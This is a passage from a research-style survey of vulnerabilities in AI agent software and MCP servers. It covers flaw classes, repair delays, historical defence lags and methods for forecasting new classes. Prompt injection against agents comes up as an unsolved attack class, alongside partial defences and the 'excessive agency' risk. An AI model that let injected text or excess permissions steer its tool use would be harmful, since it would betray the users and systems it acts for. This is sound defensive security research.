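Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) made nearly the same search in the same month for *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*. They found 116 records in the NVD and judged that 35 concerned open-source MCP servers, whereas He et al. had only 11 server flaws. The two searches returned almost the same number of records, so most of the gap probably comes from decisions about which ones to keep.

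Shi and colleagues then searched the public issue reports for 100 popular servers and found 18 more flaws, bringing their total to 53 flaws in 45 servers. Command injection accounted for 27 of them (51%), followed by path traversal with nine and unauthorised access with six. The rest were four cases of DNS rebinding, three of server-side request forgery, two of code injection and two of SQL injection. An attacker could trigger 40 of the flaws when an agent called a tool, and the other 13 when the server registered its tools with the client.

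Command injection made up 29% of the smaller dataset, but with only 24 records, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 49%. Both studies support the prediction that command injection and path traversal will be common in MCP software, but neither can be used to estimate the share of either class precisely.

### How maintainers responded

Shi and colleagues also examined how the servers' maintainers handled each report. They classed 33 responses as high-priority repairs and eight as low-priority repairs. In nine other cases the maintainers replied but did not repair the flaw, and in three they did not respond.

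The 41 repairs took 37.3 days on average. Another 12 flaws were still unrepaired when the study ended and had been public for an average of 92.3 days. The 37.3-day average leaves them out, so it makes maintainers look faster than they are. Even if maintainers had repaired all 12 on the study's last day, the overall average would have been about 50 days.

The repairs changed an average of 204 lines across 3.3 files, and four of the 41 did not work. One difficult case was Markdownify, a server that converts web pages to plain text and could be made to fetch pages from a company's internal network. Its maintainer added a check for private addresses, but a user pointed out that the check came from another project and had the same loopholes.

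Because repairs were slow, the researchers tried adding security warnings to the tool descriptions and having the model review each call. In a test with GPT-4o, an older model, this cut the share of malicious prompts that succeeded at least once from 64% to 0.1%. This could help while a server waits to be fixed, but the flaws are literal recurrences, so anyone who can call the server without a model can still exploit them.

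### Searching the servers directly

Reported flaws can represent only a small part of the software in use. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites an estimate of more than 21,000 MCP-related endpoints on the internet in May 2026. The set of exposed servers also changes quickly. Of the 464 servers the study's scanner confirmed in one July run, 193 were missing from the next run three days later.

Two teams looked for flaws in the servers themselves instead of relying on reports. One of these studies, *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026), used static analysis, which examines code without running it, on 222 Python servers. It found at least one weakness in 191 of them (86%) and produced 15,962 findings. Of these findings, 30.4% were missing authorisation, 15.9% exposure of sensitive information, 15.3% missing authentication and 6.7% SQL injection.

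These figures are hard to interpret because the study gives no error rate for its scanners. A server that runs on one person's computer and accepts requests only from that person's agent may not need a login, so some of the missing checks may be harmless. The researchers also had a language model draft 54 search queries based on the 2025 CWE Top 25, so any resemblance between their findings and that ranking is partly a result of how they searched.

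The other team ran the servers. Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026), in *ToFu*, used fuzzing, which sends a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it misbehaves. An ordinary fuzzer looks for crashes, but a tool that reads a forbidden file may appear to work normally. ToFu therefore used the tool descriptions to decide what counted as a failure:

1. A language model read a tool's description and chose relevant checks from a fixed set of 74. For an argument described as a file path, it might choose the check for path traversal.
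2. The model also wrote a first set of test inputs, adapting known attacks to the tool's arguments. ToFu then kept varying these inputs and calling the tool with them for 60 seconds, without any further help from the model.
3. It reported a flaw if, for example, the tool opened a file outside the permitted folder or accepted an input it should have rejected.

Only 273 servers from a catalogue of 13,875 MCP projects ran well enough to be tested fully. Many others needed passwords or outside services. ToFu reported 508 possible flaws. Manual review removed 103 false positives and 152 duplicates, leaving 253 flaws in 118 servers.

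Of these, 115 were reflected output, in which a tool returns hostile text without making it safe to display. Another 64 were path traversal, and 58 were log injection, in which an outsider's text can forge or corrupt log entries. The rest were seven server-side request forgeries, five data leaks, three command injections and one leftover temporary file.

Command injection made up about 1% of the flaws in Ananto and colleagues' tests, compared with 51% of the reported flaws that Shi and colleagues collected. One likely reason is that people are more willing to investigate and report a flaw that gives an attacker control of a computer than one that corrupts a log. Ananto and colleagues also didn't count running a script as a flaw in tools meant to run scripts. Path traversal's share differed less, at 25% of the flaws in the tests and 17% of those in the reports.

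The number of flaws found also depended heavily on which checks were used. ToFu originally had no check for reflected output or data leaks. The researchers added both after a test run revealed flaws that no existing check covered, and those two checks account for 120 of the 253 confirmed flaws. In another experiment on the same servers, they used only a basic set of checks and didn't let the model select others. The number of possible path-traversal flaws fell from about 100 to zero.

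### Do agents differ from other software?

The table compares several classes' shares in four of the datasets with the classes' ranks in MITRE's 2025 CWE Top 25. The first dataset counts labels, so an advisory with both command-injection labels would count twice.

| Class | Rank in 2025 Top 25 | 295 GitHub advisories | 24 MCP records | 53 reported server flaws | 253 flaws found by fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
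| Cross-site scripting or reflected output | 1 | 6% | 4% | 0% | 45% |
| SQL injection | 2 | 4% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Path traversal | 6 | 6% | 21% | 17% | 25% |
| Command injection | 9 | up to 14% | 29% | 51% | 1% |
| Code injection | 10 | 8% | 17% | 4% | 0% |
| Unsafe deserialization | Below 10 | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Log injection | Below 10 | under 4% | 0% | 0% | 23% |

Five of the ten most common labels in the GitHub advisories are also in the top ten of MITRE's ranking. The most obvious difference is that MITRE's top ten includes three memory errors and the advisories' includes none. This probably reflects programming languages more than anything specific to agents. Of the advisories, 162 concerned Python packages and 96 concerned packages from npm, the main source of JavaScript and TypeScript code, and ordinary code in these languages avoids most memory errors.

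A fairer comparison would use all Python and npm advisories from the same 13 months, but none of these studies makes it. Shifat and colleagues leave a comparison with other software to future work, and their hand-labelled sample provides only weak evidence. The share of advisories with the general command-injection label rose from 7.5% to 11% after they excluded packages with no connection to language models. With 100 advisories, chance could easily explain the increase.

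In the closest available comparison, Ma and colleagues found that the flaws in language-model systems that an attacker could exploit without a model fell into much the same mix of classes as flaws in conventional software. Path traversal, cross-site scripting, server-side request forgery and resource exhaustion were all prominent. The conventional flaws appear to come from collections built for testing repair tools. Some of these collections cover C programs, so they are an imperfect match for Python and JavaScript.

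Most of the 41 flaws that needed a model were injection flaws, but this is partly a result of how the researchers chose them. The model's output had to cause the harm, and a common way for that to happen is for another program to run the output.

Agent software therefore seems to have much the same coding flaws as other software written in the same languages. It may well have more command injection, because many of its tools are built to run other programs. That would explain the high share of command injection in the two MCP datasets, but so would a tendency to report the most serious flaws.

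### Known flaws in the packages beneath an agent

A search for terms such as "MCP" will miss flaws in the general-purpose packages that agents depend on, because advisories for those packages need not mention AI. In *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems*, Ji, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied what such flaws do in a running agent. They checked MCP servers, tools and the packages these depend on against a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, and found 52 known flaws in 49 projects. For each flaw, they built an input designed to trigger it, then ran a complete agent task.

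The flaw took effect in 51 cases. In 32 of these, the effect reached the model's input. With path traversal, for example, the model might receive the contents of a file outside the permitted folder. In another 15, the effect reached the tool's result, but the host removed or converted the relevant part before the model received it. In the other four, the effect never appeared in the tool's result.

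A flaw can have serious effects that the tool's result doesn't report to the model. For example, it might let an attacker change a file. If the result doesn't mention the change, the model and a user who reads only the conversation may have no sign of it.

The researchers designed the inputs to trigger these flaws, so the success rate of 51 out of 52 does not measure how often the flaws cause harm in normal use. The researchers later assembled 50 more cases, and 22 had no harmful effect. In 16 of those 22, the agent's tool could reach the vulnerable code, but the conditions for an attack were missing or the code did no damage. Counting every vulnerable package an agent depends on would therefore overstate the danger, though counting only advisories that mention agents would miss some of it.

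### Testing the "nothing new" finding

Shifat and colleagues concluded that software built around language models has inherited old classes of coding flaw and shows no new ones. The other studies support this for ordinary code. In a detailed study of six serious MCP flaws, He and colleagues found that none required a new attack technique. Every type of flaw in the dataset of 53 server flaws is also known from earlier platforms.

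Counting CWE labels is a weak way to find new kinds of flaws, because they will usually be filed under the nearest old label. For example, spacy-llm, a package for language processing, had a flaw that let attackers run code through the templates it uses to build prompts. Its advisory is labelled simply as code injection.

Advisories may not use a suitable label even when one exists. Prompt injection had its own label, CWE-1427, throughout the period that Shifat and colleagues studied. They manually identified prompt injection in 18 of their 100 advisories. They also list every pairing of an OWASP risk with a CWE label that occurred at least four times. Prompt injection with CWE-1427 is not on that list, so at most three of the 18 advisories carried the label.

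OWASP's ten risks also don't cover every advisory. The researchers marked those that fitted none of the ten as miscellaneous. They don't report how many there were, but their other figures imply roughly 15 to 20 of the 100. Many of these may be conventional flaws that have little to do with a model.

Some problems never reach the vulnerability databases. Of the 53 flaws that Shi and colleagues collected, 18 came only from public issue pages, so a study limited to the NVD would have missed about a third of them. Records of prompt injection are probably even less complete, since the CVE rules advise against assigning numbers to attacks that merely get past an imperfect filter. Shifat and colleagues found no advisories about misinformation or leaked system prompts, and suggest that reporting habits may be the reason.

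The "nothing new" finding is therefore good evidence about the code around the model, but much weaker evidence about structural recurrence.

### What a missing class can show

None of the 24 MCP records or the 53 server flaws is labelled as a race. To judge how much this means, suppose that races make up a share p of all agent flaws and that each record is an independent draw. The chance that a sample of n records contains no races is:

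P(none) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If races make up p = 0.4% of agent vulnerabilities, a sample of 24 would contain none about 91% of the time (0.996²⁴ ≈ 0.91). Shell command injection had that share of CVE records in 2006, long before it returned to the top ten. The last column of the table assumes that half of all races are labeled as something else, as happened with the flaw in Cursor's approval of tool servers. This reduces the visible share to 0.2%.

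| Records in sample | Chance of no races at 0.4% | Chance of no races at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 91% | 95% |
| 53 | 81% | 90% |
| 295 | 31% | 55% |
| 748 | 5% | 22% |

At the 0.4% rate, a study would need about 748 records for a 95% chance of including at least one race condition. The true number is probably higher, because the records aren't fully independent. For example, three of the 24 MCP records concern mcp-server-git.

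If races made up 12% of agent flaws, a sample of 24 would still contain none about 5% of the time. For a sample of 53, the equivalent share is 5.5%. The smaller dataset therefore can't rule out that races are as common as some of the leading classes in the GitHub advisories. The published counts for those 295 advisories don't show how common races are either, because Shifat and colleagues list only the ten most common labels. The tenth has 11 records, so each race label could have from 0 to 11.

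The direct searches can't fill the gap. ToFu tests one call at a time, and Ananto and colleagues acknowledge that static analysis is better suited to finding file-system races. Kumar and colleagues used static analysis, but none of the 51 classes they found is a race, and their own queries covered only classes from the Top 25. Races do occur in agent software. OpenClaw's developers repaired four in its approval system, all of which a study limited to MCP servers would have missed.

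## How long defences took

Developers already know how to prevent most of the coding flaws found so far in agent software. A forecast therefore depends heavily on how long known fixes take to reach the programs that need them. Some measurements of that delay exist for older vulnerability classes.

### Four dates

Four dates mark the main stages in the history of a class:

1. the first public account of the flaw (t₁)
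2. the first sound fix, meaning a method that prevents the flaw if developers apply it correctly (t₂)
3. the fix on by default, when a shared component such as a compiler, browser or operating system applies it unless somebody turns it off (t₃)
4. a measured decline in the class (t₄)

The defence lag to each stage runs from the first account:

lag to fix = t₂ − t₁

lag to default = t₃ − t₁

lag to decline = t₄ − t₁

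The interval t₃ − t₂ is the time during which a fix existed but each developer had to choose to use it.

The fourth date is the hardest to establish. The share of buffer overflows in CVE records fell for years and then rose again, so any decline is provisional until it has lasted a long time.

Many classes have not reached the later stages, and leaving them out makes the average lag too short, as it does with the unrepaired flaws in MCP servers. Suppose two classes declined after 5 and 10 years, and a third has not declined after 25 (statisticians call such a case right-censored). The average is 7.5 years without the third class and at least 13.3 years with it. The median of all three is 10 years, however long the third takes.

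### Seven classes compared

The table uses the earliest account with a firm date, so finding an older one would lengthen the lag. "So far" means up to December 2026.

| Class | Public by | Fix available | On by default | Years to fix | Years to default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack overflow | November 1988 | January 1998 (partial) | May 2003, OpenBSD | 9.2 | 14.5 |
| Symbolic-link race | 1996 | 1996 | September 2012, Linux | 0 | 16 |
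| SQL injection | December 1998 | By 1997 | Not yet | 0 | 27.9 so far |
| Cross-site scripting | February 2000 | February 2000 | Not yet | 0 | 26.8 so far |
| Cross-site request forgery | June 2001 | By 2008 | August 2020, Chrome | Up to 7 | 19.2 |
| Cloud credential theft by request forgery | August 2014 | November 2019 | November 2023, AWS console | 5.3 | 9.3 |
| Integer overflow in Solidity | April 2018 | By April 2018 | December 2020, Solidity 0.8.0 | 0 | 2.7 |

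A stack overflow is a buffer overflow in the memory where a program keeps track of its function calls. The Morris worm used one to spread across the internet in November 1988. The fix in the table is the stack guard, which detects many of these overflows before an attacker can take control. It is only a partial fix because the faulty code remains. Languages that check every memory access existed before 1988, but using one meant rewriting the program.

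Java programmers had prepared statements, the fix for SQL injection, in 1997, before the first public description of the attack. But databases still accept queries that a program has pasted together, and browsers still run injected scripts unless a website opts into a defence. Some web frameworks protect their users by default, such as Django, which has encoded output automatically since version 1.0 in 2008. Developers who don't use such a framework get no default protection from the database or the browser, so the table lists both classes as unfinished.

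The median lag to default for all seven classes is 16 years. Excluding the two unfinished classes lowers the median to 14.5 years and the average from at least 16.6 years to 12.3. These seven well-known classes are not a random sample, so the figures are only a rough guide to other classes.

In four of the table's seven rows, developers had a fix by the date of the first account listed. Most of the delay came afterwards, while using the fix was optional.

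### Working out one row

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out machines through its EC2 service. The Capital One attacker obtained credentials from the internal address of EC2's metadata service.

Riancho's *Pivoting In Amazon Clouds* (2014) showed how to reach that address through a web application that fetches any address a visitor supplies. InfoconDB (2014) dates the talk to 6 August 2014, which gives t₁. The true date may be earlier, because DeepSec (2013) advertised a talk by Riancho with the same title for its 2013 conference.

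AWS launched a second version of the metadata service, IMDSv2, in November 2019. It requires a program to open a session before reading metadata, which most forged requests cannot do. That launch date is t₂, so the lag to fix is 5 years and 3 months. The date applies only to the provider's fix, because application developers could already block internal addresses.

The third date depends on what counts as a default. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023) lists several steps:

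| Step | Date | Lag from August 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Default in the operating system Amazon Linux 2023 | March 2023 | 8 years 7 months |
| Default for quick launches from the web console | November 2023 | 9 years 3 months |
| Default for newly released machine types (planned) | Mid-2024 | About 9 years 10 months |

The main table uses November 2023, when AWS changed one of the ordinary ways to start a machine. In March 2024, AWS also added a setting that lets customers make IMDSv2 the default for all new machines in their account (AWS, 2024). According to AWS's documentation, this setting does not change existing machines.

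There is no fourth date yet. Published figures show how many machines enforce IMDSv2, but not whether attackers steal fewer credentials.

### Memory errors in Android

Android provides the clearest evidence of a lasting decline. Memory errors accounted for 76% of its vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024, according to Google figures quoted in Help Net Security's *The number of Android memory safety vulnerabilities has tumbled, and here’s why*. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% in 2025. In relative terms, the share fell by an average of at least 20% a year.

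The number of memory errors fell along with their share. Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) reports 223 in 2019 and 85 in 2022, a fall of about 27% a year.

Google achieved this without replacing most of the old code. Android's *Memory unsafety* says that more than 70% of the platform's code was in memory-unsafe languages and that rewriting it all was not feasible. Google's developers wrote more new code in safer languages, including Rust, which Google introduced for platform code in Android 12. They added few new memory errors, and the old ones gradually became rarer as people found and fixed them.

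Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has about 0.2 memory errors per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 for C and C++. The Rust estimate is based on a single flaw, which developers fixed before release, in about five million lines. If that flaw was a chance find, the true rate could easily be several times higher. The Rust code is also younger, so people have had less time to find its flaws. Neither problem could plausibly explain a difference this large.

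Counting from 1988, memory errors took 31 years to begin this decline, and the evidence covers only one vendor's product. Memory errors still ranked high in MITRE's 2025 list, so defences against the class as a whole remain incomplete.

### How long old flaws survive

A vulnerability class declines slowly even when developers make no new mistakes, because old flaws can remain in the code for years. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter measured how long flaws lasted in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005, then searched earlier versions of the source code to find when each one had entered.

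Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 (62%) were already present in version 2.3, the first in the study. At least 61% of the lines in the final version, seven and a half years later, had not changed since then.

The flaws from version 2.3 took a median of 2.6 years to find. This is a lower bound because it includes only flaws found by 2005. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. The researchers' model suggested that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws. If so, version 2.3 had about 129, and about 42 remained. However, it was the only one of the seven models they tried that met their standards.

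Fewer reports could also mean that fewer people were looking for flaws. Ozment and Schechter had no data on search effort, and they acknowledge that their figures leave out changes that made flaws less severe.

In an earlier paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out a constant rate of flaw discovery in any given piece of software. Ozment and Schechter point out that the database behind that analysis often misidentified the version that introduced a flaw. They chose OpenBSD for its developers' attention to security, so their result may not apply to less careful projects.

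In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020. They found a median lifetime of 477 days across 263 vulnerabilities, and a tenth of the flaws lasted more than 7.3 years. The median is lower than Ozment and Schechter's partly because of how the two studies dated flaws when it was unclear which change had introduced them. Ozment and Schechter used the earliest possible date, while the later study's main figures use the latest.

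The later study also found that buffer overflows introduced into OpenBSD before 2011 had a median lifetime of 1,073 days, compared with 603 days for those introduced afterwards. This difference may overstate progress, because flaws from the second period had at most nine years in which to be found, and any that survived longer are missing from the data. Newly written code showed no steady improvement in either OpenBSD or Firefox. Both projects relied largely on memory-unsafe languages, whereas Android changed the language of its new code.

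### Browser defences that websites had to choose

*How the Web Tangled Itself*, by Stock, Johns and colleagues, uses the Internet Archive to trace how popular websites adopted defences. It covers up to 500 of the most important sites for each year from 1997 to 2016. The table shows five defences that a site could switch on and the years Chrome, Internet Explorer and Firefox began to support them.

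| Defence | Purpose | Browser support | Sites using it in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Frame-Options | Controls which sites may display a page inside their own | 2009–2010 | 53% |
| Content-sniffing control | Stops the browser from guessing a file's type | 2008–2016 | Almost 47% |
| HTTP-only cookies | Hides login cookies from scripts | 2001–2008 | Over 40% |
| Strict Transport Security | Requires encrypted connections | 2010–2015 | Almost 30% |
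| Content Security Policy | Limits which scripts may run | 2010–2012 | Under 10% |

The most useful comparison is between X-Frame-Options and Content Security Policy. Two years after all three browsers supported X-Frame-Options, 20% of the sites used it, and after four years, more than 40% did. Content Security Policy reached only about 10% in four years. A developer can add X-Frame-Options to a single page that needs it, but a useful Content Security Policy has to cover the whole site and allow for every outside script. Stock and colleagues concluded that adoption depended largely on ease of use, regardless of how much protection a defence offered.

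Adopting a defence did not always make a site safer. Between 2007 and 2012, about 12% to 14% of the sites had a form of cross-site scripting caused by faulty code in the page itself. By 2016 the figure had fallen to about 8%, but Stock and colleagues found no sign that the new defences had an immediate effect on overall security. Early adopters of X-Frame-Options had none of these flaws, probably because they were more careful in general. Later adopters had about as many as everyone else.

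None of the sites with a Content Security Policy had the flaw either. The policies cannot be the reason, because the browser did not apply them to the archived pages during the tests.

The archive's crawler could not log in, so the study missed pages and cookies that only members see. The adoption figures are therefore minimums.

### What made the lags short or long

Solidity had the shortest lag in the main table. Nearly everyone who wrote Ethereum contracts used its compiler, so one change there reached every developer who moved to the new version. The change made overflow checks the default, in a release that deliberately broke compatibility (Solidity, 2020). According to Solidity's documentation, the checks were common enough to justify this. They slightly increased the cost of running a contract, and they did not protect contracts already on the blockchain, whose code their owners usually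 cannot replace.

Defaults take longer when they break existing programs. The new default in Chrome applied to SameSite, a cookie setting that can stop the browser from attaching a cookie to requests from other sites. Chromium's *SameSite Updates* records a cautious introduction:

- October 2019: Google switched on the new behaviour for half the users of early test versions.
- February 2020: A small group of ordinary users received it.
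- 3 April 2020: Google withdrew it from ordinary users because of the COVID-19 pandemic.
- 14 July 2020: The rollout resumed.
- 11 August 2020: Google raised the target to all users of recent versions.

In *Cookie-related status updates*, Veditz (2020) replied to a message in which Google's Mike West also blamed unexpected breakage for the withdrawal. Veditz wrote that Mozilla was testing the same default in Firefox and tracking the sites it broke, but had no release date. Chrome kept an exception to avoid breaking logins. For two minutes after a site set a cookie without a SameSite setting, Chrome would still send it with certain requests from other sites.

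Linux had a similar difficulty with symbolic links. Developers had discussed restricting links in shared folders since 1996, and Linux 3.6 turned on such a restriction by default in September 2012. The next month, project leader Linus Torvalds turned the default off because it had broken a program for distributing files. Linux distributors then had to decide whether to turn it on. The 16 years in the table are therefore the time from 1996 to a default that the kernel kept only briefly.

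Customers had to opt in to enforcing IMDSv2, and adoption was slow. Datadog Security Labs' *Misconfiguration spotlight* reports that as many as 93% of EC2 machines did not enforce it in September 2022, almost three years after its launch. Enforcement rose from 21% in 2023 to 32% in 2024, according to Datadog Security Labs' *From detection to enforcement*. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) reports that it reached about half in 2025, with lower rates among older machines.

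Part of the rise came after the new defaults, but their effect can't be separated from that of publicity in the data. In 2024, the average organisation enforced IMDSv2 on 47% of its machines, compared with 32% of all machines, so organisations with many machines had probably made less progress. The same edition of Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* notes that Microsoft's and Google's clouds enforced similar protections by default.

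How long a defence takes also depends on who has to do the work and who is harmed without it. After the Capital One theft, US senator Ron Wyden wrote to Amazon to ask whether the attacker had used server-side request forgery, and said that experts had warned about the flaw for years. Datadog's *State of AWS Security* quotes his letter. AWS nevertheless described both versions of its metadata service as "fully secure" and presented the second as an additional layer of protection. Customers had to change their programs, and the people whose data the attacker copied had no say in the decision.

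### What this means for agents

A fix usually already exists for ordinary flaws in agent software, so the only delay is in applying it. The length of that delay probably depends on who can apply the fix.

A check in a shared software kit can spread quickly. MCP's TypeScript kit began to block DNS rebinding by default in December 2025, about a year after the protocol appeared. No defence in the table became a default that quickly. But existing servers stay vulnerable until their developers upgrade, much as existing EC2 machines kept their old settings. The kits for other languages also needed their own fixes.

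Checks on file paths and commands are harder to provide centrally because only the server's developer knows which folder or program a tool should use. The flaws these checks prevent resemble SQL injection and cross-site scripting, which have gone more than 25 years without a default defence in the shared component.

Repository settings that run commands fall in between. A few companies make the most popular coding agents and can send updates to all their users, so each can fix a flaw quickly once it knows about it. But each has to make the change itself, and some had not done so five years after Sonar's warning.

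Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) argues that AI-assisted development and autonomous agents are worsening familiar cloud risks such as misconfigurations and weak identity controls. If so, opt-in protections such as IMDSv2 now matter more, and slow adoption does more harm.

Prompt injection is at an earlier stage, as it still has no sound fix more than four years after Willison named it. The time that SQL injection or request forgery took to reach later stages is therefore a poor guide, because developers already had a sound method to adopt for those flaws. Stack overflows are a closer precedent. For years the main defence for existing programs was partial, and it became the default while the underlying flaw remained.

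Partial defences against prompt injection could follow the same course. The browser study suggests that simpler defences will probably spread faster, even if they protect against fewer attacks. A fixed limit on payments resembles X-Frame-Options, because a developer can add it to one tool. CaMeL is more like Content Security Policy, because it needs policies for each kind of work and changes how the whole agent operates.

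### Whether AI shortens the lag

AI has made flaws much faster to find. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to give organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds vulnerabilities. Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software, and publishes the results on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Openwall, which hosts security mailing lists, preserved the dashboard's figures for 22 May (Openwall, 2026).

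| Vulnerabilities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Over those 164 days, total reports grew by about 21 a day and total patches by about three. The true gap was probably wider, because Anthropic removed duplicates and withdrawn findings from the November total (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

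An even larger queue had built up before the reporting stage. By 2 November the models had produced 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security companies had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits how fast flaws are reported. It also sent maintainers 3,225 findings without this outside review, and some of those may be false.

The patched share was 12%, but many of the reports were only weeks or months old, so maintainers may still patch some of the other 88%. These recent reports are unfinished cases, like those in the main table. To measure the lag properly, researchers would need the date of each report and each patch. They would also need to know when users installed the patches, because a patch doesn't protect a computer that still runs the old version.

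Two critics doubted the published data. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the low number of patches strange and objected that Anthropic would not release details. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the dashboard with Anthropic's separate ledger of individual findings. About five months into the project, the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws and the ledger showed 202.

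Garrity also found that maintainers rated the flaws as less severe than Claude did. Of the findings both rated, Claude classed 91.5% as critical or high, while maintainers classed 51.3% that way. In 18 cases, someone had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it, and Garrity expects this to happen more often as unreported findings age.

Companies appear to fix flaws in their own products faster than open-source maintainers do. In its May update on the project, Anthropic reported that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic has an interest in the project's success, and more patches may partly reflect more discoveries. Still, a difference would be unsurprising, because large vendors can assign paid staff to the work,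 while many open-source maintainers have to do it in their spare time.

A model can write the patch, but somebody still has to check it. In Ma and colleagues' tests of repair programs, most patches either broke the feature or left the flaw open.

Faster discovery could shorten how long old flaws survive. If OpenBSD's remaining flaws take people years to find, a model that finds them in weeks would reduce their number much sooner, provided that maintainers can fix them quickly enough. About two-thirds of the CVE records on Anthropic's dashboard in November concerned memory errors, mostly in established C and C++ projects where such flaws have accumulated over decades.

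The largest delays in the main table had other causes. Browser makers knew about cross-site request forgery long before 2020, and AWS customers could have switched to IMDSv2 in 2019. AI could help by rewriting the programs that a new default would break, but the Glasswing figures cover only individual repairs.

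## A forecast for agent systems, worked through

Forecasters need a method to estimate a probability from the old classes, their records and their defence lags. They have four main methods, and each needs different evidence.

### Four methods and what each needs

Extending past counts into a forecast requires several years of consistently labelled records. Older software has such records, though simple extensions of a trend often failed even there. MCP records only begin in 2025, and the mix of vulnerabilities in a young product can change within weeks. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, sorted 470 advisories for OpenClaw, the agent with the approval races, by the part of the program affected. In February 2026, the largest group, with 46 of 190 advisories (24%), concerned the part that decides which commands may run. At that share,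 the group would have included about 68 of the next 280 advisories, but it included 31.

Reference-class forecasting starts from how often something happened in similar cases, then adjusts for what is special about the new one. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) retells an example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose team was designing a school curriculum. Team members expected to finish their proposal in 18 to 30 months, but it took them eight years. After they made their estimates, Kahneman had asked an experienced member about similar teams. About 40% had given up, and none of the others had finished in less than seven years.

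The method needs a set of cases that the forecaster chose without looking at the outcomes. For races in agents, one reasonable set is the 24 MCP records, none of which is labelled as a race. Another is the 446 OpenClaw advisories that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*. Ten of those (2.2%) are labelled as check-to-use races. The forecaster would start from quite different points depending on which set they used.

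Structured analogies are useful when there are too few cases for a frequency but several past situations resemble the new one. Green and Armstrong's procedure has five steps:

1. An administrator writes a short description of the situation and lists its possible outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits experts, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many similar past situations as possible.
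4. The expert rates how similar each one is and matches its outcome to one of the listed outcomes.
5. The administrator derives the forecast by a fixed rule, such as taking the outcome of the most similar case.

Green and Armstrong tested structured analogies on eight real disputes, including a strike by nurses and a hostile takeover. Experts who used their own judgement picked the right outcome 32% of the time, barely better than the 28% expected from guessing. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time. The published version, *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), gives the same figures.

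Accuracy rose to 60% for experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, but this figure is based on 23 forecasts. Neither working with colleagues nor having more years in conflict management helped. In the 22 cases where the experts' own forecasts contradicted their analogies, those forecasts were right 25% of the time, while the fixed rule applied to the same analogies was right 45% of the time.

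This is thin evidence for applying the method to software. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the methods at random, and eight disputes are a small sample. Their results don't justify expecting 46% or 60% accuracy from vulnerability forecasts. The more transferable lesson is to collect several analogies before making a forecast, and to decide in advance how the analogies will determine it.

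The last method is to check whether the new platform contains the cause of an old vulnerability class. It doesn't need counts of past cases, so it can cover a class with no recorded cases yet. Zhang and colleagues did this for OpenClaw with STRIDE, an established checklist of six kinds of threat. They marked where untrusted data enters the agent, where the agent hands work to tools, and where it contacts the network. At each place they asked what data an attacker controls, what powerful operation follows, and which piece of code lies between the two.

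The result depends on what the checker can observe. Zhang and colleagues left out a denial-of-service category because their tools examine code without running it. A forecaster who copied their five categories would have none specifically for resource exhaustion, the label on 17 of the 446 advisories.

Suwansathit and colleagues' work includes a small test of cause-checking. In February 2026, three of the ten places on their list where an attacker could reach OpenClaw had no advisories. By April, the host operating system had three, the connection to the model provider had two, and communication between agents had one. They regard this as confirmation that their list had the right scope, but the confirmation is modest because a list meant to cover every interface was likely to catch something among 280 new advisories.

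A cause can also be widespread without producing the most reports. Endor Labs' *Classic Vulnerabilities Meet AI Infrastructure* reports that, of 2,614 MCP implementations the security company studied, 82% had file operations prone to path traversal and 34% had functions related to command injection. Yet both collections of reported MCP flaws contain more command injection than path traversal. Checking causes therefore helps more in predicting whether a class will occur than in predicting its share of reports.

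### What an analogy predicts

*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, September 2026) matched OWASP's ten risks for language-model applications to older web flaws and, where possible, to CWE labels. It turned the analogy into a test by comparing four things: how the attacker's influence enters, how the system processes it, which security boundary it breaks, and what harm results. The paper matched prompt injection with cross-site scripting, SQL injection, code injection and command injection, and excessive agency (giving the model too much freedom) with missing authorisation and missing authentication.

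If these matches describe shared causes, advisories about a given risk should tend to carry the matching CWE labels. In the advisories that Shifat and colleagues labelled by hand, prompt injection was concentrated among injection flaws, as the mapping predicts. Excessive agency was also concentrated there, although the mapping connects it with missing permission checks. Only 20 advisories in the sample had that risk, and many of them also involved prompt injection, which may explain the result. A fair test would use new advisories and hide the CWE labels from the people who assign the risks.

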